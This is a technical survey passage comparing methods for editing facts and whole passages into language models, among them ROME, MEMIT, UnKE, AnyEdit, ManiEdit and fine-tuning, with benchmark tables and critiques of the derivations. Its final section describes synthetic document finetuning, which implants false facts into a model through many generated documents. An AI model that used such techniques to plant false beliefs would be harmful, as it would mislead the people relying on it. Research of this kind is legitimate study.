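The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 90% for MEMIT-Merge, but none of the results for 100 facts comes close to that. The figure probably applies to smaller batches, since it describes batch sizes at which MEMIT's own rate is around 50%. Smaller batches are more relevant to passages, which yield about 6 to 14 triples in AKEW. Rewording is still a problem, since MEMIT-Merge answered only 32% to 44% of reworded prompts correctly in the 100-fact batches.

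Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT-Merge also fails when the user asks a question or gives an instruction instead of repeating the wording of the edit. Their fix, RoSE, replaces $C$ with the identity matrix and averages the gradients from several phrasings of each fact before combining the facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists same-subject edits among the field's unsolved problems, particularly for long texts, and suggests jointly choosing the targets for a set of edits.

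### AlphaEdit on triples from a passage

Zhou and colleagues compared splitting a text into triples with training on the whole text. They used AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT, to write the triples into Llama3-8B-Instruct. The test prompts are questions about individual facts or sentences to complete, such as "Marek Edelman was known for his involvement in". The table shows ROUGE-L F1, which is lower when an answer has missing or extra words.

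| Method | AKEW, completions | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit on triples | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the text | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |

AlphaEdit achieved between half and three quarters of fine-tuning's improvement. It scored much higher on the completions than UnKE and AnyEdit, which edit with the whole passage and scored below 20, barely above the unedited model. Splitting therefore has an advantage when users need single facts rather than the full text.

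Extraction errors cannot explain why AlphaEdit fell short of fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues assumed perfect extraction and built the triples directly from the test questions, which should have favored AlphaEdit. Yet in one example the edited model gave 1927 as the start of the actress Blanchette Brunoy's career, while the passage gives the 1930s.

They believe that editing the triples from one passage independently creates inconsistencies or logical conflicts, because the triples are closely related. They cite Dong and colleagues in support but did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to write only one triple from each passage and check whether its score rises. The length of the answers may also be a cause, since many are phrases, such as "the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising during World War II", rather than single names like those in CounterFact.

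### Keeping the context with event descriptions

A triple also leaves unclear which other facts should change with it. In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the example of an edit that places one city near another city in a different country. Either city might now be in the other's country, and the triple doesn't specify which city moved. When they put such statements in a model's prompt, the model's predictions of the first city's country became less certain.

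They call the old facts that remain true during an edit its deduction anchor. They propose editing with a description of an event, which gives the new fact a context and so indicates what stays fixed. GPT-3.5 wrote these descriptions for CounterFact edits that could plausibly happen in the future. It also wrote five questions for each, including one that the description does not answer, to which the correct response is "I don't know".

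However, the researchers had to split the descriptions into triples again to use ROME and MEMIT. The table shows an automatic evaluator's scores, from 0 to 1, for LLaMA2-7B-Chat after one event. The model had to complete sentences for which the description determines the correct completion.

| Method | Consistency with the event | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.324 | 0.894 |
| ROME on triples | 0.331 | 0.671 |
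| MEMIT on triples | 0.334 | 0.629 |
| Self-Edit | 0.512 | 0.804 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.726 | 0.903 |

ROME and MEMIT hardly improved consistency and made the text less natural, often by repeating words from the description. The experiment doesn't show whether the events' context would have helped the methods, because the split removed most of it.

Self-Edit, the researchers' own method, keeps the description whole. The unedited model writes questions about the event and answers them with the description in its context. The researchers then fine-tune the model to recite the description before each answer. Fine-tuning on the descriptions alone reached a consistency of only 0.340 to 0.351 in tests with more events, so the generated questions and answers appear to account for much of the gain.

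Newer editors combine separate facts with the full passage. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* describes an editor that first writes question-and-answer pairs about single facts into early layers, then writes the passage into deeper ones. The paper's own method, Foveated, doesn't need these pairs. For locate-and-edit methods, it searches for a separate target for each sentence, keeping the preceding text in context so that a word like "he" keeps its meaning. During the search, it randomly shifts that text's position information, which makes it harder for the model to rely on context instead of learning the fact.

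## Editing more tokens or more weights to store a passage

Splitting a passage into triples breaks the links between its facts, so several newer editors keep the text whole. They move the edit away from the subject's tokens. UnKE trains more weights to produce a single vector, while AnyEdit and its successors store the text in several vectors. After the edit, a model can recite the passage almost word for word, but it gets more than half of the questions about the passage's details wrong.

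### UnKE trains a whole layer

Deng and colleagues edit the last token of the question, the only prompt token whose hidden state can reflect the entire question. UnKE has three steps:

1. Run the question through the model and record each token's hidden state after layer 7.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search for a change to the last token's hidden state that makes the whole answer probable. The search takes 25 steps of gradient descent and gives a target vector $z$.
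3. Train all the weights of layer 7, attention as well as MLP, for 50 steps so that the layer produces $z$ at that token.

The search resembles MEMIT's, but the third step replaces MEMIT's formula. The output of one matrix is linear in its weights, which is why ROME and MEMIT can solve for the change directly. The output of a whole layer is not, so UnKE approaches the target gradually by minimizing

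$$\underbrace{\sum_i\sum_p \|f_\theta(t_{i,\le p}) - h_{i,p}\|^2}_{\text{preservation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\|f_\theta(q_{\le j}) - h_j\|^2}_{\text{causal}} + \underbrace{\|f_\theta(q_{\le n}) - z\|^2}_{\text{learning}}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is layer 7 with weights $\theta$, applied to the outputs of layer 6. The question's tokens are $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the $t_i$ are sample texts, and each $h$ is a hidden state from before the edit. The preservation loss keeps the layer's outputs for ordinary text unchanged, using 20 samples drawn at each step from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. The causal loss keeps the outputs for the question's earlier tokens unchanged, and the learning loss moves the last token's output to $z$.

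Deng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in LLaMA2-7B-Chat:

| Version | BERTScore, original question | BERTScore, reworded | FactScore | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UnKE | 99.6 | 93.1 | 42.5 | 29.7 |
| Without preservation loss | 99.0 | 94.9 | 38.7 | 29.4 |
| Without causal loss | 21.2 | 26.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Without either | 9.3 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 27.6 |
| Training only the MLP part | 95.4 | 87.9 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
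| Training only attention | 92.7 | 81.6 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The edit fails without the causal loss, probably because the search finds $z$ while the other hidden states have their original values. Later layers attend to those states, so if training changes them, $z$ is no longer in the context it was optimized for.

The preservation loss has a smaller, mixed effect. Without it, the model answered fewer detailed questions correctly but did slightly better on reworded ones. MMLU fell by only a quarter of a point, but it is a poor measure of what the loss protects because the score had little room to fall. The unedited model scored 29.8 on these four-option questions, where guessing would give 25.

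The full method's ROUGE-L score was 98.7 on the original question and 77.7 on the reworded one. Editing passages in batches of 64 widened that gap, with scores of 99.5 on original questions and 60.5 on reworded ones, while FactScore stayed at 42.9. Editing any layer from 5 to 10 gave original-question scores above 85, but at layer 12 ROUGE-L fell to 63.6 and FactScore to 22.8. Deng and colleagues suggest that hidden states at that depth already contain the old answer. There may also be too few layers left to turn one vector into a paragraph.

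UnKE is less selective than ROME on short facts. On KEBench, accuracy after UnKE edits was 90.4% on other facts about the edited subject and 68.8% on other facts about the object, compared with 96.8% and 76.8% after ROME. However, UnKE avoids estimating $C$ from Wikipedia, which helps explain why it took 10.5 hours on the whole of UnKEBench, while MEMIT took 27.75. Excluding the time for that estimate, UnKE is slower, at 22.9 seconds per passage compared with 16.4 for MEMIT in tests by Jiang and colleagues.

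### AnyEdit stores the passage in chunks

AnyEdit gives each vector less text to produce. It cuts the passage into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$, either at sentence boundaries or after a fixed number of tokens, which Jiang and colleagues set to 40 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 50 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The token just before each chunk receives a vector that makes the chunk probable:

$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_{h_k+\delta}[Y_k \mid X,\, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1}]$$

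$X$ is the question and $h_k$ is the hidden state at the edited token. AnyEdit edits the token just before each chunk. For a 100-token passage and 40-token chunks, it edits the question's last token, then the 40th and 80th tokens of the passage. It keeps the vectors found for earlier chunks in place while it searches for later ones.

Once the search has found all the vectors, AnyEdit writes them into the weights together. The standard version uses MEMIT's formula in layers 4 to 8. A variant, AnyEdit*, trains all of layer 7, as UnKE does. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct on UnKEBench, with and without chunks. The last column measures how closely short answers to detailed questions match the correct answers.

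| Editor | Original question | Reworded question | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 28.7 | 22.6 |
| MEMIT with chunks (AnyEdit) | 93.0 | 85.9 | 41.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.6 | 25.9 | 20.7 |
| AlphaEdit with chunks | 80.9 | 72.2 | 40.6 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 78.4 | 37.9 |
| UnKE with chunks (AnyEdit*) | 99.7 | 85.8 | 41.5 |

Jiang and colleagues report two scores for AnyEdit on reworded questions, 95.6 and 85.9. The lower one is more plausible, since the higher one would mean that the model reproduces the passage better when the question is reworded than when it is asked in its original form.

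Splitting passages into chunks helped MEMIT and AlphaEdit far more than UnKE, which already reproduced passages well with one vector. Chunking increased editing time by 24.7% on average. For MEMIT on UnKEBench, the time per passage rose from 16.4 to 21.1 seconds.

Rewording the prompts caused a much larger drop on the AKEW passages built from CounterFact, where AnyEdit's score fell from about 96 to about 46. The reworded prompts seem to require a different kind of answer, since the unedited model's BERTScore also fell, from 64.0 to 40.2.

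### The mutual-information argument

Jiang and colleagues justify editing one chunk at a time with information theory. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. They first argue that making the passage more probable is equivalent to maximizing its mutual information with the question, given the edited hidden states. The chain rule then splits this quantity into one term per chunk:

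$$I(X;Y \mid E) = \sum_{k} I(X;\,Y_k \mid Y_{<k},\,E)$$

Here $E$ stands for all the edited hidden states, with $h'_k$ as the one for chunk $k$, and $Y_{<k}$ stands for the chunks before chunk $k$. To reduce each term to a single hidden state, they assume two properties of models that write from left to right:

- A later hidden state does not affect an earlier chunk, so $H(Y_p \mid h'_q) = H(Y_p)$ for $p < q$, where $H$ is uncertainty.
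- Once a chunk is known, its edited hidden state adds no further information.

Each term then becomes $I(X, Y_{<k};\, Y_k \mid h'_k)$, which corresponds to AnyEdit's search for one chunk.

The chain rule step is sound, but the others are weaker. The model computes a later hidden state from the earlier chunk, so that state carries information about the chunk even though it can't cause it. The equation in the first property therefore doesn't follow. The second property ignores that an edited hidden state can influence later text through attention. The derivation also drops a term for how well the earlier chunks predict the next one, on the grounds that $X$ is given, without showing that the term is zero or constant. The claimed equivalence also omits a term that depends on the hidden state being optimized.

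AnyEdit can be justified without this argument, because a passage's probability is the product of its chunks' probabilities, each given the text before it. Making each chunk more probable therefore makes the passage more probable, as long as the vector for one chunk doesn't make another less probable.

### μKE lets early vectors help later chunks

AnyEdit optimizes each vector for the next chunk only, even though the vector can also affect all later chunks. In *μKE*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) differentiate the loss for the whole passage and show that the gradient for an early vector contains AnyEdit's term plus a term that AnyEdit omits for each later chunk.

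Optimizing all the vectors together would include those terms, but it worked less well in their tests, perhaps because there are more numbers to adjust at once. μKE instead finds the vectors in order and gives each one a set of nested targets, like the dolls in a Matryoshka set. The first target is the next chunk, the second is the next two chunks, and so on to the end of the passage:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta_i) = -\frac{1}{N-i+1}\sum_{j=i}^{N}\lambda_{i,j}\,\log P[Y_i,\dots,Y_j \mid X,\,Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1}]$$

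$N$ is the number of chunks. With three chunks and every $\lambda$ equal to 1, the first vector's loss gives the chunks weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The nearest chunk gets the most weight because later vectors can't correct it. μKE adjusts the coefficients for each passage by setting $\lambda_{i,j}$ to 2 minus the average cosine similarity between the gradients for the nearest chunk and for the longer target. A longer target therefore gets more weight when its gradient points in a different direction from the nearest chunk's.

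Su and colleagues reran AnyEdit and compared it with μKE on UnKEBench, using MEMIT's formula for both. BLEU counts short word sequences that the answer shares with the passage.

| Model and editor | BLEU, original | ROUGE-L, original | BLEU, reworded | ROUGE-L, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, AnyEdit | 77.9 | 90.4 | 66.3 | 80.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, μKE | 90.2 | 91.8 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
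| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AnyEdit | 86.9 | 91.7 | 64.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, μKE | 96.3 | 97.0 | 75.4 | 75.3 |

The gain of 12.3 BLEU points in the Llama model is the largest in the paper, but it depends on the rerun. Jiang and colleagues had reported a BLEU score of 88.9 for AnyEdit in the same model, 1.4 points below μKE. μKE also used smaller chunks in the main comparison, 30 tokens instead of 40 in the Llama model and 20 instead of 50 in Qwen. A separate test, in which every method used 20-token chunks, is better evidence for the nested targets. In that test, μKE's scores varied least with passage length.

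Both editors made the models worse at following instructions. On IFEval, a test of that ability, Qwen scored 70.2 before editing, 65.6 after AnyEdit, and 60.9 after μKE. The versions that train a whole layer scored between 70 and 71.

### AnyEdit++ cuts the text at surprising tokens

A fixed chunk length can separate a number from its operator or split a phrase in half. AnyEdit++ keeps the rest of AnyEdit but chooses the boundaries by surprisal:

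$$S(y_t) = -\log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Tian and colleagues allow one chunk per 40 tokens of text, as in AnyEdit, and start the chunks at the tokens with the highest surprisal. They also make sure one boundary falls within the first three tokens. They call the criterion Bayesian surprise, but that term properly means how far a token changes the model's expectations about what follows. Surprisal is a substitute that takes less computation, and the two can differ. For example, an unusual name may be hard to predict without changing what the model expects next.

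Their main theoretical argument concerns interference between chunks. When MEMIT's formula writes several vectors at once, the change in output for the key $k_j$ is

$$\Delta k_j = \delta_j\,(k_j^\top A k_j) + \sum_{t\neq j}\delta_t\,(k_t^\top A k_j) \qquad\quad A = \Big(\lambda C + \sum_i k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The first part is the intended change, and the sum is interference, which Tian and colleagues call crosstalk. The interference disappears if $k_t^\top A k_j$ is zero for every other chunk. Tian and colleagues treat this product as proportional to the cosine similarity of the keys, but that would require $A$ to be close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Because $C$ weights some directions far more than others, two keys can be almost perpendicular and still interfere. Tian and colleagues do show that the new boundaries make the chunks less alike in meaning, lowering their average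 similarity from 0.594 to 0.509.

On EditEverything, the average BLEU score rose from 72.6 to 75.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 81.8 to 85.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 42.3 to 50.1 for Llama-2-7B. The largest gain was on code with Llama-2-7B, from 50.8 to 70.5. Qwen's scores for biology and news fell slightly. On UnKEBench passages, the gain was only 2.6 points. Better boundaries seem to help most when the text has a strict structure or the model is weak.

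### ManiEdit stores passages one after another

The scores so far come from models that the researchers restored after each edit or batch. A model in use would have to keep earlier passages while learning new ones. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies chunked editing to do this. The paper describes the method in terms of manifolds, curved surfaces near which the keys are thought to lie, but we can explain its two main changes with MEMIT's formula.

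ManiEdit's first change is to cut the text at tokens whose keys have a high leverage score, whereas AnyEdit++ cuts at tokens that are hard to predict. The score is $k^\top\Sigma^{-1}k$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over 100,000 Wikipedia samples. Apart from a constant factor, this is the $s$ in MEMIT's formula. Rare keys score high, so an edit at one of these tokens achieves more of its intended change and disturbs ordinary text less.

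The second change protects earlier edits. For the passage at step $t$, with keys $K_t$ and required changes $R_t$, the update is

$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^\top P_{t-1}\,\big(P_{t-1}K_tK_t^\top P_{t-1} + \lambda\Sigma\big)^{-1}$$

For the first passage, $P_0$ is the identity matrix and this is MEMIT's update for a single layer. After each edit, ManiEdit changes $P$ to remove the directions of the keys used so far. This reduces the effect of later updates on those keys but doesn't eliminate it. In a calculation with 500 passages and 1,427 keys, a typical update's effect on all earlier keys combined was about 0.3 times its effect on its own keys. Without $P$, it was about 9 times as large.

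The table shows ROUGE-L scores after 500 successive UnKEBench edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. MOSE edits the weights by multiplying them by a rotation instead of adding to them. MEMIT is applied in chunks here, and AnyEdit uses AlphaEdit's formula.

| Editor | Original question | Reworded question | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT with chunks | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| UnKE | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
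| AnyEdit | 14.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| MOSE | 31.8 | 31.0 | 26.9 |
| ManiEdit | 37.3 | 35.6 | 32.3 |

The first three editors left the model scoring below the 23.7 that Jiang and colleagues measured for the unedited model on the original questions. Deng and colleagues had called UnKE robust to sequential editing, but they tested only 64 passages. ManiEdit avoided the collapse and still scored 35.0 after 1,000 edits. However, a score of 37.3 is only about 18% of the way from the unedited score to a perfect one, so the model had lost, or never learned, most of the passages' wording.

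Protecting earlier edits contributed much more to this result than the choice of chunk boundaries. When Liu and colleagues replaced $P$ with a penalty on changes to earlier keys, the score on original questions fell from 37.3 to 6.4. Returning to fixed-length chunks lowered scores by an average of 3.8 points across models and datasets.

### What the newer editors keep from ROME and MEMIT

All five editors still first find a vector with the weights frozen and then change the weights to produce it. They no longer edit at the last subject token, so none of them needs a triple or even a named subject.

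| Editor | Edited tokens | Weights changed | How the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Last subject token | Second MLP matrix, one layer | Exact formula |
| MEMIT | Last subject token | Second MLP matrix, several layers | Least-squares formula |
| UnKE | Last token of the question | One whole layer | Gradient descent |
| AnyEdit, μKE | Last token before each chunk | As in MEMIT or UnKE | As in MEMIT or UnKE |
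| AnyEdit++ | Token before each surprising token | As in MEMIT | As in MEMIT |
| ManiEdit | Tokens with rare keys | Second MLP matrix, one layer | MEMIT's formula with earlier edits protected |

UnKE departs further from MEMIT than the chunked editors do. It doesn't treat an MLP matrix as a linear memory, and it doesn't use the formula or the matrix $C$. The chunked editors built on MEMIT keep all three, and their results show that the formula can store long texts if each vector only has to produce a short stretch of text.

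Moving the edit also changes what protects other facts. ROME relies on different names having different keys. These editors can't, so they rely on the context that attention has added to the edited token and on their penalties for changing ordinary text.

### Reciting a passage and knowing its facts

After UnKE edits, LLaMA2-7B-Chat recited passages almost perfectly but answered only 42.5% of detailed questions about them correctly. The unedited model could answer nearly all of these questions when the passage was in its prompt, so the edited model failed on questions whose answers were in text it could recite.

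Better recitation does little to close this gap. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the three chunked editors scored between 80.9 and 99.7 on recitation, but between 40.6 and 41.7 on detailed questions. The question scores use ROUGE-L, so a correct answer can lose points for extra words. On the AKEW passages built from CounterFact, adding chunks to UnKE raised recitation from 98.4 to nearly 100 while the score on detailed questions fell from 63.2 to 59.0.

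These editors may do badly on the detailed questions mainly because their search and training include neither those questions nor any like them. UnKE's vector for George Rankin makes the model begin a particular paragraph after the question "What is George Rankin's occupation?" A question about the causes Rankin supports ends in a different hidden state, which layer 7 may not turn into the stored vector. If it does, the vector makes the model more likely to start the paragraph from the beginning instead of naming the causes. With AnyEdit, the model may have to recite the preceding text to reach the vector for the relevant chunk, because that vector belongs to a token inside the passage. Chunking can't be the main cause, though, because UnKE has no vectors inside the passage and does about as badly.

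One could test this by having the edited model recite the passage and then answer a detailed question with the recitation still in its context. If accuracy rose to about 95%, the facts would be in the weights but accessible only through recitation.

μKE and AnyEdit++ report no scores on detailed questions, so their gains concern recitation alone. Zhou and colleagues found in 2026 that UnKE and AnyEdit barely beat the unedited model on new questions about a passage. Nor is near-perfect recitation particular to these editors. On the EditEverything texts where AnyEdit++ had a BLEU score of 75.0 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tian and colleagues measured 99.9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

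## Training on the passage instead of editing

Tian and colleagues got near-perfect recitation from ordinary fine-tuning, but earlier papers on editing passages report very poor results for some forms of fine-tuning. Later experiments suggest that badly chosen training settings caused much of those poor results. Fine-tuned models also answer questions about a passage better than models edited with UnKE or AnyEdit, but they have trouble with facts from late in the text.

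### Why fine-tuning looked weak

Fine-tuning on a passage uses gradient descent to change the weights $\theta$ so that the model predicts the passage's tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ with a lower average error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta[x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t]$$

Fine-tuning doesn't require a triple or a subject. Researchers can train on the passage alone, or put a question before it and compute the loss only on the passage.

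In the ROME paper, fine-tuning could insert short facts but spread them to neighbouring subjects. On passages, fine-tuning seemed to fail completely. The AnyEdit paper gives fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct a ROUGE-L score of 11.4 on UnKEBench, less than half the unedited model's 23.7. Training on a text should not make a model worse at reproducing it, and *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* treats the result as a sign that the fine-tuning baseline was faulty.

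That baseline, FT-L, computes its loss only from the prediction at the last token of the prompt. This is enough for a one-token answer, but with a paragraph it doesn't train the model to predict the later words from the earlier ones.

### The training choices that mattered

*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* tests different fine-tuning settings on the AKEW passages built from CounterFact, using Llama3-8B-Instruct. The overall score in the table averages ROUGE-L over the original question, the reworded question and unrelated prompts, whose answers should not change.

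| Fine-tuning setup | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Second MLP matrix of one layer, loss on all answer tokens | 71.3 |
| Same matrix, loss on the final prediction only | 21.6 |
| Second MLP matrix of every layer, loss on all answer tokens | 17.9 |
| Two attention matrices of one layer, loss on all answer tokens | 70.2 |

The choice between MLP and attention weights made little difference. Training every layer's MLP matrix worked very badly, but this may be due more to step size than to the number of layers. The paper gives a single learning rate for fine-tuning, and a step that works for one matrix could be far too large when every layer changes at once.

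Prompt format also affected the scores. Instruction-tuned models are trained with a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. With AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, using the template raised the overall score from 56.3 to 70.6.

The best setup for direct fine-tuning changes the same kind of matrix as ROME, yet it reproduced the AKEW passages almost perfectly. One such matrix can therefore hold enough information for a passage, which makes it more likely that ROME's trouble with long texts comes from how it computes the change.

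### Tuned fine-tuning compared with the editors

The next table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct after one edit at a time.

| Method | UnKEBench, original | UnKEBench, reworded | AKEW, original | AKEW, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.2 | 42.4 | 49.7 | 26.3 |
| MEMIT | 29.8 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 15.9 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 79.3 | 98.0 | 34.1 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 43.3 |
| Tuned AdaLoRA | 93.9 | 71.9 | 100.0 | 75.2 |
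| Tuned fine-tuning | 100.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 65.5 |

Fine-tuning's main advantage is on reworded questions. Its AKEW scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose its settings on the same dataset and model. But the advantage held on UnKEBench and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where fine-tuning scored 97.0 on reworded UnKEBench questions and AnyEdit scored 51.3. The AnyEdit paper reports 82.6 for AnyEdit on that test, still well below fine-tuning's score.

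Fine-tuning's lead also grew when the researchers wrote 100 AKEW passages in one batch. It scored 99.7 on the original questions, compared with 75.4 for UnKE and 45.3 for AnyEdit. AdaLoRA fell to 23.5, so good results on single passages don't guarantee good results on batches. On reworded questions, fine-tuning scored only 49.2 at this batch size.

On detailed questions about the passages, fine-tuning had a FactScore of 77.9, compared with 51.8 for AnyEdit and 42.6 for UnKE. The paper gives no score for the unedited model, which may already have been able to answer some of the questions correctly.

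### Questions about the text

Zhou and colleagues provide that missing baseline, though with a different scoring rule. They fine-tuned one MLP module at layer 21 for at most 25 steps on the passage, with no question in front, then asked the model about individual facts. The table gives ROUGE-L F1 scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct, including scores for COIN, their own version of fine-tuning.

| Method | AKEW, completions | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, questions |
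|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 34.4 | 17.1 |
| AnyEdit | 19.7 | 35.3 | 13.6 |
| AlphaEdit on triples | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.0 | 23.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

After an edit with UnKE or AnyEdit, the model did little better than before on completions and slightly worse on both sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues say their setup generally reproduces the two editors' published recitation results, so a faulty installation probably doesn't explain the poor scores. They suggest that both editors tie the passage to the particular question used for the edit.

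The tuned version of fine-tuning in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* also learned each passage as the answer to one question, yet it had the best FactScore, so the question alone can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts the model's predictions at every token of the passage, whereas UnKE trains a layer to produce one vector at the end of the question. A later question about a detail may resemble some part of the passage more than it resembles the original question.

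Fine-tuned models also tend to say too much. On UnKEBench, fine-tuning had a recall of 57.3 but a precision of only 31.5. In one example, the passage gives the biologist Kalevi Kull's date of birth and then cites a birth certificate. Asked when Kull was born, the fine-tuned model began with "According to his birth certificate" and kept reciting that sentence without giving the date.

Models still have difficulty combining facts after fine-tuning. On multi-step questions from MQuAKE, fine-tuning made the new answer more probable than the old one in 71.7% of cases, compared with 42.0% for ROME. But the fine-tuned model's output exactly matched the new answer only 5.6% of the time. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, 2025) also reports that models have trouble applying fine-tuned knowledge in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

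### Context reliance

The AKEW questions follow the order of the passage, so Zhou and colleagues could compare early facts with late ones. Scores fell steadily for facts later in the passage. ROUGE was up to 56.0% lower for facts after the sixth than for the first, and BERTScore was up to 38.3% lower. The decline appeared in both Llama and Qwen models, with direct fine-tuning and with two forms of LoRA.

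The researchers call the cause context reliance. During training, a fact late in the passage always follows several other sentences, and the model learns it as a continuation of them. A user's question doesn't include those sentences, which would explain why the right answer became probable again when the researchers restored them.

That recovery is good evidence that the weights had stored something the question alone could not retrieve. It is less certain how much of the recovery comes from the edit, because the earlier text also shows who the question is about, which could help an unedited model guess. Running the same test on the unedited model would separate the two effects.

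The decline persisted after 10, 20 and 30 training steps, and it was steeper in the larger Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Splitting the passage into sentences did not stop the decline, and training on paraphrases lowered recall at every position. The paraphrases kept the original meaning, so each fact probably still came after much the same information.

### What the theorem proves

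Zhou and colleagues also prove that a single training step can cause context reliance in a very simple transformer. The step uses one example in which two earlier tokens receive nearly all the attention. Token $p$ is relevant to the answer, and token $q$ is incidental. Token $q$ receives $\delta$ times as much attention as $p$. Before training, each token favours a few words of its own with a score of $r$, and the correct answer is not among them.

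One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives these scores, where the highest-scoring word is the model's prediction:

| | New answer | Words that $p$ favoured before |
|---|---|---|
| With $q$ | $\eta$ | $r/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ |
| Without $q$ | $\eta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ | $r$ |

Suppose that both tokens get equal attention, so $\delta = 1$, and that $r = 0.71$ and $\eta = 0.8$. With $q$ present, the new answer scores 0.80 and the old words score 0.50. Without $q$, the new answer scores only 0.57 and the old words score 0.71, because the training step split the new association between the two tokens and $p$ alone doesn't hold enough of it.

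The theorem's result depends on a narrow choice of numbers, with $r$ set to about $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and the learning rate $\eta$ between $1/(1+\delta^2)$ and 1. If $\eta$ were above 1, the new answer would win even without $q$. The proof also has a gap, since it omits a comparison between the new answer and the words that $q$ favours. If $\delta = 2$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the conditions hold, but one of those words beats the new answer by 0.4 to 0.3 when both tokens are present. Also requiring $\eta$ to exceed 0.5 would fix this.

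Zhou and colleagues describe context reliance as an inherent consequence of gradient-based training, but their theorem shows only that it can happen. They acknowledge that they don't know how many steps on varied data would change the result. Their experiments are stronger evidence that it happens in real models.

### COIN's two added losses

COIN adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning. The first, the context alignment loss, compares the model's prediction from the whole preceding text with its prediction from only the last $k$ tokens:

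$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta[\,\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t]\,\big\|\,P_\theta[\,\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t]\big)$$

Near the start of the passage, where fewer than $k$ tokens are available, the short context is all the preceding tokens. For instruction-tuned models, $k$ is 5. The penalty is small when the model predicts the next token about as well without the earlier sentences.

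The second term protects the model's other knowledge. If $W_0$ is the original matrix and $W$ is the trained one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \|(W - W_0)\,C\|^2$$

where $C = K_0K_0^\top$ comes from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia, as in ROME. Zhou and colleagues present this as equivalent to penalizing changes in the layer's outputs, $\|(W - W_0)K_0\|^2$, but it weights common directions more heavily. With the matrix $C = \text{diag}(1, 4)$ from the earlier examples, a change along the common direction costs 16 times as much as an equal change along the rare one. Penalizing the outputs themselves would make it cost 4 times as much.

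On AKEW completions in Llama3-8B-Instruct, adding only the alignment loss raised F1 from 51.8 to 58.6, while adding only the consistency loss changed almost nothing. On UnKEBench questions, the consistency loss alone raised F1 from 36.0 to 40.7, mainly by making the answers more precise, and the alignment loss alone raised it to 39.2. The gains were smaller in the pretrained version of Llama3-8B, which has had no instruction tuning. In that model, ordinary fine-tuning already scored 54.6 on UnKEBench, and COIN scored 56.6.

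COIN reduces context reliance but does not remove it. ROUGE still fell by 22.9% from the earliest facts to the latest, compared with 41.8% for fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the window is fixed, while some facts need more context than others. Computing the alignment loss also requires extra passes through the model.

A short window may have another drawback. One AKEW passage says that the actress Blanchette Brunoy "began her acting career in the 1930s". If each word is one token, the five tokens before "1930s" are "her acting career in the", which would fit any actress. The alignment loss therefore trains the model to predict "1930s" from words that don't identify Brunoy. Zhou and colleagues found that the model kept its general abilities on the GLUE language tests after a batch of 256 edits, but those tests would not detect false dates for other actresses.

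### Thousands of documents about one fact

If a fact becomes tied to the text before it, one remedy is to present it in many different texts. Synthetic document finetuning does this on a large scale. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built on a pipeline Anthropic published in April 2025 and compared synthetic document finetuning with prompting and AlphaEdit. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than most editing papers use, and 24 false facts ranging from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity.

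They start with a description of several paragraphs in which the false fact is true. A second language model then:

1. lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers
2. proposes specific documents of each type
3. writes them
4. criticizes and revises each one.

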